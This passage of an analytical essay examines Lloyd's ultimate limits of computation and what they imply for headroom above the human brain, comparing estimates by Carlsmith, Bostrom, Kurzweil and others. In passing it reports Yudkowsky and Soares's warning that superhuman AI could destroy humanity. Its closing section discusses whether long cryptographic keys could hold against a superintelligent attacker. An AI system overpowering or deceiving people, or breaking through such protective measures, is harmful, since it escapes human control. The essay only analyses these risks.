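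Lloyd wrote that further work on physics and computation was needed to determine whether the definition makes sense for the universe as a whole, and he reported in *The Computational Universe* that famous scientists had sent him "hate mail". He began his defence in that book with the example of a coin, which registers a bit by lying heads or tails and flips that bit repeatedly as it spins through the air, while its atoms register and change far more information. If computing means only processing information, everything computes, but Lloyd accepted that many people mean more than that by the word.

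Pancomputationalism is the view that every physical system computes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) uses a rock warming in the morning sun to illustrate the trouble with this view. If we label the rock's successive temperatures 0, 1, 0, 1, it seems to act as a NOT gate that takes its own output as input. One reply is that a real gate would also have responded correctly to a different input, whereas the rock's next temperature depends on the sun. This requirement rules out arbitrary labels, but it still lets every system compute something. In *Does the Solar System Compute the Laws of Motion?*, Campbell and Yang ask whether philosophers should accept that consequence.

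If rocks and hurricanes compute in the same sense as laptops, calling something a computer explains very little about it. A galaxy also fits indefinitely many computational descriptions, at different scales and with different time steps, and there is no obvious way to choose one as the computation it performs. Müller (2008), in *Pancomputationalism*, distinguishes the claim that the world is a computer from the claim that it can be described as one, and objects to both. A stricter definition in the encyclopedia would exclude nearly all of the 10^120 operations, because it requires a process that people could use to solve a problem, with inputs and outputs they can read, a rule specified in advance and results they can repeat.

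Lloyd's main answer is that the universe computes as well as changes. As he had argued for the laptop, almost any physical interaction can in principle support universal computation, the ability to run any program. Working computers show that the laws of physics permit digital computing. In the talk he admitted that he had not proved that the universe can perform universal computation, but he thought it plausible. He also thought it would help explain why the universe is complex, because short programs can produce intricate results and quantum fluctuations keep supplying random bits that could act as programs. In *The universe as quantum computer* (2013), he concluded provisionally that the universe allows quantum computation.

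This is a good argument that matter can be made to compute. It gives much less support to the claim that matter has been computing all along, and none to the figure of 10^120, which depends on counting every possible quarter-turn as an operation. Of the three readings, the upper limit is the most useful, though it applies only to operations that are quarter-turns.

### The limit on the future

Lloyd's totals concern the past, and (t/t_P)² would keep growing forever if nothing limited it. In *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004), Krauss and Starkman argued that the accelerating expansion of the universe does limit future computation. They assumed that dark energy, which causes the acceleration, keeps a constant density. The expansion rate H then settles to a constant, and anything farther away than c/H recedes faster than light and becomes permanently unreachable.

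They imagined a civilisation that sends out self-replicating machines in all directions at nearly the speed of light. The machines turn all the matter they meet into radiation and beam it home. Only matter within half the horizon distance is close enough for its energy to return, which is an eighth of the volume, and expansion weakens the returning radiation to an eighth of its energy on average. The civilisation can therefore collect at most 1/64 of the matter energy within the horizon. This comes to

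E = Ω_m c⁵/128GH,

where Ω_m, about 0.3, is matter's share of the total energy density. The result is about 3.5 × 10^67 joules.

The horizon of an accelerating universe emits faint radiation, as a black hole does, at a temperature of ħH/2πk, or about 3 × 10^-30 kelvin. A computer can stay colder than this only by continually using energy for refrigeration. Krauss and Starkman assumed that processing each bit takes kT ln 2 of energy at that temperature, and obtained a limit of 1.35 × 10^120 bits for the entire future. If the machines instead compute where they find matter and send back only the results, the total is about a sixth as large, because they have limited time before they lose contact. Krauss and Starkman added that Moore's law cannot last more than 600 years, which is about 400 doublings at 18 months each, or a factor of 10^120.

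The generous assumptions about the machines don't invalidate an upper limit. The energy assigned to each bit is more doubtful, since by Landauer's principle only erasure has to dissipate kT ln 2. Ćirković and Radujkov, in *On the Maximal Quantity of Processed Information in the Physical Eschatological Context*, had earlier used the same lowest temperature and the same energy per bit, and acknowledged that they were ignoring computers that release no heat. A reversible computer could take many steps for each bit it erased, so 1.35 × 10^120 doesn't limit the number of operations.

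Reversibility only partly avoids this limit. Krauss and Starkman reached the same number by calculating the maximum entropy of the collected energy, which limits memory. A machine with finite memory that never erases anything can keep running, but it must eventually repeat itself. It would also need to erase the record of any errors it corrected.

The limit depends on dark energy staying constant. Profumo and colleagues note that if it decayed or changed form, the horizon might not exist or could become infinitely large, and the argument for a finite limit would fail. Krauss and Starkman found that the limit would be much tighter if dark energy grew stronger.

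### A limit on physical law?

Some physicists draw a more radical conclusion from these finite totals. Davies, in *Emergent Biological Principles and the Computational Properties of the Universe*, starts from Landauer's view that a theory of physics should not rely on calculations that nobody could carry out in the real universe. If so, 10^120 limits how precisely the laws governing particles can determine what happens, and a sufficiently complex system can have further laws of its own. Davies puts the threshold near the size of a small protein. A chain of n amino acids, chosen from 20 kinds, can have about 10^(1.3n) sequences, or about 10^(2n) structures if each amino acid can take five orientations. The number of structures passes 10^120 at 60 amino acids and the number of sequences at 92, while real proteins have between about 60 and 1,000 amino acids. The match is less impressive than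 it looks, because predicting how one protein behaves doesn't require surveying every possible protein. Davies also concedes that real proteins fold without trying every shape and that calculations can take similar short cuts. Beenakker (2007), in *Hempel's dilemma and the physics of computation*, makes the related proposal that physics ends where the universe's capacity to compute runs out. Both proposals need Landauer's premise as well as Lloyd's number, so a physicist who thinks that laws hold whether or not anyone can calculate their consequences has no reason to accept either.

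## The figures as a measure of room above the human brain

Davies and Beenakker used Lloyd's totals to argue that physics has a boundary. Most writers on artificial intelligence who cite the figures stress how distant that boundary is. They argue that if a kilogram of matter could perform 10^50 operations per second, the human brain is nowhere near the best that physics allows, which leaves room for greater minds.

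The figures reached these writers within days of their publication in *Nature* on 31 August 2000. On 3 September Wei Dai (2000), in *NewScientist article on the ultimate laptop*, sent Lloyd's abstract to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who hoped to use technology to overcome human biological limits. A day later John Clark (2000) posted Lloyd's closing lines there. In them, Lloyd calculated that Moore's law, if it continued, would take 250 years to close the gap of 40 orders of magnitude between the computers of 2000 and the ultimate laptop. He thought it "highly unlikely" that the law would continue that long.

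In 2005 the inventor Ray Kurzweil credited a "cold" one-kilogram computer with up to 10^42 calculations per second, about 10^16 times as many as all human brains together. His upper figure is a hundred times Lloyd's estimate for a kilogram of ordinary matter. Kurzweil also gave the universe a capacity of 10^90 calculations per second, but Lloyd's 10^90 measures memory in bits. Dividing Lloyd's 10^120 operations by the age of the universe gives about 10^102 per second, a trillion times Kurzweil's figure.

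In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) compared Lloyd's laptop with Summit, a supercomputer that he judged to have more raw power than a human brain. The laptop would be about 10^33 times faster than Summit and have four trillion times the memory. Russell concluded only that anyone who calls the human mind the upper limit of what is physically possible should explain why.

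### Arguments that do not need Lloyd

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom started from existing engineering ideas and arrived at a total of 10^85 operations. Solar collectors surrounding a star like the Sun could capture about 10^26 watts. Computers running near Landauer's minimum energy for erasing a bit could use that power to perform about 10^47 operations per second. The total assumes about 10^20 stars within reach, each shining for 10^18 seconds. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the book, gives the equivalent as 10^58 emulated human lives, each run by simulating a brain on a computer. Bostrom allowed 10^18 operations per second for each emulation, or roughly 10^27 for a century of life.

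Bostrom regarded 10^85 as a lower bound, because reversible or colder computers could do more with the same energy. The estimate does not depend on exotic physics, but it measures how many minds could exist in the future and gives little information about how capable any one of them could be.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that superhuman AI could destroy humanity, compare the speeds of transistors and neurons in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to their book on the subject. Transistors switch billions of times per second, whereas even the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times per second. They argue that even if reproducing the effect of one neural spike took a thousand transistor operations, performed one after another, a machine could still go through the steps of human-style thought 10,000 times faster than a person.

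The thousand operations are a guess about the longest chain of dependent steps, not the total work of simulating a neuron, and the comparison leaves out the work of deciding whether to fire. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody has settled how many transistors that decision takes, but they would be surprised if its longest chain had to be much longer than a thousand steps. The extra speed would also need more hardware. If a brain's work takes 10^15 operations per second, running it 10,000 times faster takes 10^19.

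### The argument from Lloyd's limit

The argument from Lloyd's figures has four premises:

1. A human brain performs about 10^15 operations per second.
2. Physics allows a kilogram of matter about 10^50 operations per second.
3. Machines can get near enough to this limit to leave the brain far behind.
4. A machine that performs more operations can be more intelligent.

Together, the four premises imply that minds far beyond human ones are physically possible. The famous numbers come from the first two, but most of the difficulty is in the other two.

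### How much does a brain compute?

The most thorough estimate comes from Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy that drew on conversations with more than 30 experts. Carlsmith counted floating-point operations, or FLOPs, which are single steps of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. One method estimates how much arithmetic a model of the brain's neurons and synapses would need to perform the brain's tasks. Another starts with a part of the brain that existing software can roughly imitate, such as the visual cortex, and scales up the software's FLOPs to the whole brain.

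Carlsmith found a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOPs per second plausible, thought it more likely than not that 10^15 would be enough, and put the chance that a computer would need more than 10^21 at under 10 per cent. A 2018 review of Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* gives a figure of about 10^17 FLOPs per second for simulating a brain, and Kurzweil used a range of 10^16 to 10^19.

The brain's energy supply provides a check on estimates of its computing power. The brain runs on about 20 watts, which at body temperature Landauer's principle limits to roughly 7 × 10^21 bit erasures per second. Carlsmith thought it unlikely that matching the brain would require more computation than a bound of this kind allows, but did not consider the method conclusive. A brain that computed without erasing information would not be subject to the bound.

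One objection is that nobody knows what to count as an operation. Reilly and Lloyd count a "bio-op" whenever a chemical bond forms or breaks in the processes that keep an organism alive and reproducing. A covalent bond takes about one electronvolt and weaker bonds take less, so a human body using 100 watts performs 10^20 to 10^22 bio-ops per second. By their estimate, all the world's electronic computers together perform about as many operations. But the count covers the whole body, not just the brain. Even in the brain, much of the chemistry keeps cells alive, and a computer that did the brain's thinking would not have to copy it.

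The units also differ, because a FLOP consists of many elementary logical steps, perhaps a thousand at high precision. 10^15 FLOPs per second could therefore mean 10^18 operations per second in Lloyd's sense.

The headroom is still large on any of these counts. If a brain performs 10^15 operations per second, the ultimate laptop is 10^35 times faster. The smallest gap, a factor of 10^18, comes from comparing 10^22 bio-ops with the 10^40 operations per second that Lloyd estimated for a kilogram of ordinary matter. In *Natural Intelligence* (2025), Lloyd and Reilly estimate that all life on Earth has performed between 10^50 and 10^52 bio-ops in its history. The ultimate laptop would match the lower figure in a fifth of a second and the higher one in under 20 seconds.

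Carlsmith warns that, besides speed, a computer needs enough memory, and connections fast enough to keep its processors busy. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a brain, storing the strengths of all its synapses would have taken 10,000 terabytes of memory. He did not have that much, so the program had to regenerate the brain's anatomy at every time step.

### How firm is the limit?

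The usual objection to the figure of 10^50 operations per second is that an upper limit does not show that anything can reach it, as Lloyd acknowledged. A defender of the argument can instead use the figure of 10^40 for ordinary matter, which is still 10^25 times an estimate of 10^15 for the brain.

Machines that compute faster than Lloyd's rule allows, as in Jordan's counterexample, would leave more room above the human brain than Lloyd's figures imply, so the counterexample does not support the sceptic's case.

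### Can machines get near enough?

Heat is a much more serious problem. Modern transistors release about 10^-16 joules per operation, so a chip that uses a kilowatt can perform about 10^19 operations per second. If every operation erased a bit at room temperature and released only Landauer's minimum, the same kilowatt would support about 3.5 × 10^23. Improving ordinary chips can therefore raise their efficiency by at most a factor of roughly 35,000, or 15 doublings.

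Lloyd's 10^40 operations per second far exceed that. If each operation erased a bit at room temperature, the one-kilogram computer would have to give off about 3 × 10^19 watts of heat, more than 150 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The large gaps of 10^25 or 10^35 therefore depend on computers that almost never erase bits.

Lloyd gave another reason why real machines fall short of the limit. The ultimate laptop uses as few particles as possible for each bit, while an ordinary laptop spreads each bit over many. This redundancy makes memory stable and easy to control, so engineers have good reason to keep it even where physics would let them get closer to the limit.

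Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and computer hardware, has argued that the brain is already close to the best energy efficiency a conventional computer can reach. At 20 watts and 10^15 operations per second, the brain uses 2 × 10^-14 joules per operation, about seven million times Landauer's minimum at body temperature. Cannell accounts for this gap by arguing that one operation at a synapse does the work of many reliable binary steps, and that sending signals along the brain's wiring takes much of the energy. Critics replied that Cannell's minimum energy for moving a bit along a wire is not a law of physics, since better cables can carry signals farther using less energy.

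Even if Cannell is right, his claim is about efficiency at a given power, and a machine can use more than the brain's 20 watts. A computer that used 10,000 times as much power as a brain would draw 200 kilowatts. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost $20 an hour, which is less than many skilled workers earn. Cannell's argument also leaves out reversible computers, which Lloyd's larger figures require.

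With reversible computing, the headroom above the brain could be anything up to Lloyd's limits. Ordinary chips have much less, though still a considerable amount. At Landauer's minimum, with a thousand erasures for each FLOP, a kilowatt would support about 3.5 × 10^20 FLOPs per second, equivalent to about 350,000 brains on Carlsmith's central estimate. Practical losses would reduce that number, but a machine could also use far more than a kilowatt.

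Lloyd's 250-year extrapolation covers 40 orders of magnitude, or 133 doublings, which implies one doubling about every 1.9 years. Nvidia rates its Rubin processor, a 2026 chip for AI, at 50 petaflops, or 5 × 10^16 FLOPs per second, on numbers of only four bits. Reaching the ultimate laptop from there would take 113 more doublings, or about 210 years at Lloyd's pace. Reaching the 10^40 operations per second of ordinary matter would take 77 doublings, or about 145 years.

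The dates are very rough. Lloyd's starting point was 10^10 operations per second, but Science News' *Going to digital extremes* put the best chips of the time at 10^13, and that difference alone shifts the dates by about 19 years. Some of the progress since then comes from using simpler arithmetic, and a Rubin chip with its cooling is not a one-kilogram laptop. More importantly, a chip that keeps erasing bits would reach Landauer's limit after about 15 doublings in efficiency, long before the hundredth, so the extrapolation implicitly assumes a change to reversible computing within a few decades.

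Reilly and Lloyd are more pessimistic about present designs. Training a large language model takes megawatts, while a brain runs on about 20 watts, which they describe as an efficiency gap of 10^5. They also expect errors to become the main constraint on AI systems that run for long periods, since correcting them uses up energy and fresh memory. They think the path to artificial general intelligence is to develop new kinds of computing that work closer to the efficiency of living cells, rather than to scale up current architectures. They suggest that the ultimate AI may resemble biochemistry more than digital logic.

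The figure of 10^5 compares unlike things. Training happens once, and the resulting model can then run in any number of copies, whereas 20 watts is the power needed to run one brain. If 10^15 FLOPs per second are enough for a brain's work, a Rubin chip drawing around two kilowatts can deliver them for about 40 watts, only twice what the brain uses. This estimate favors the chip, because it ignores memory and assumes that four-bit arithmetic is precise enough. Still, an efficiency gap mainly makes intelligence expensive and does not show that a larger machine of the same kind would fail. In November 2026, AI running on ordinary chips proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as the Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed that month in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

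### Do more operations bring more intelligence?

Lloyd's figures do not measure what the operations accomplish. Russell, who accepted that physics leaves ample room, wrote in 2019 that software, not hardware, was holding AI back. A faster computer running a poorly designed algorithm only produces the wrong answer sooner. Carlsmith similarly qualifies every estimate, saying that the computing power is enough only with the right software, which may be very hard to create.

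*Superintelligence 8* quotes a review of Bostrom's book by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring a similar gain in power. Bostrom had pointed out that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans control of the planet. Davis answered that the much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. An elephant has a far bigger brain than a mouse but not correspondingly more power, and a supercomputer might compare to a person in the same way.

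Kaj Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, replies by drawing on research into human expertise to ask how a machine could improve on the abilities that make people experts, such as simulating events in the mind and recognising patterns. Sotala concludes that the limits to prediction are real, but that AI could still substantially surpass human intelligence. This evidence is more useful than a count of operations because it concerns abilities that matter in practice. It supports a claim about substantial improvement, but gives no reason to think that a machine 10^35 times as fast would be 10^35 times as intelligent in any sense.

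Some problems would take far too long to solve even on Lloyd's laptop. Deciding whether a map can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbouring regions match may take about 2^1000 steps for a difficult map with a million regions. Russell calculated that this would take 10^275 years on Summit and 10^242 years on Lloyd's laptop. The example means that any machine, however fast, will have to make many real decisions imperfectly. It does not show that machines must stop at the human level, because people cannot solve such cases either.

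Each extra bit in a secret key doubles the number of possible keys, so the gap of 10^35 between a brain and the ultimate laptop lets an attacker search keys only 116 bits longer in the same time. The smaller gap of 10^18 allows 60 extra bits. There are about 2.6 × 10^120 possible 400-bit keys, so trying them all at one operation each would use up Lloyd's total number of operations for the universe.

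Omohundro (2014), in *The Whole Universe Can't Search 500 Bits*, used this limit to reassure people worried about superintelligence. He started from 10^122 operations, or about 2^406, and concluded that the whole universe could not search every combination of 500 bits, even as a giant quantum computer. A cryptographic system that an attacker could break only by trying every 500-bit key would therefore hold against the most powerful superintelligence.

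The calculation is right for an ordinary search but not for a quantum one. Grover's algorithm, a quantum method for searching an unsorted list, finds one item among N in about √N steps. For 500 bits, that is about 2^250, or 2 × 10^75, steps. Even if each step took a million elementary operations, the total would be a tiny fraction of the universe's capacity of 10^122 operations.

Omohundro's conclusion may still hold for a different reason. The steps of Grover's algorithm must run one after another, and only about 8 × 10^60 Planck times have passed since the Big Bang, so no single machine could have completed 2^250 steps even at one per Planck time. Dividing the keys among k machines shortens the search only by a factor of √k. At 10^15 steps per second, roughly the flip rate in Lloyd's computer of ordinary matter, the search would need about 10^85 machines to finish within the present age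 of the universe, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Fewer machines would be needed if each were faster, so the count of operations alone does not rule out the search. A long key also does not protect against an attacker who finds a flaw in the cipher, breaks into the computer that stores the key, or persuades someone to hand it over.
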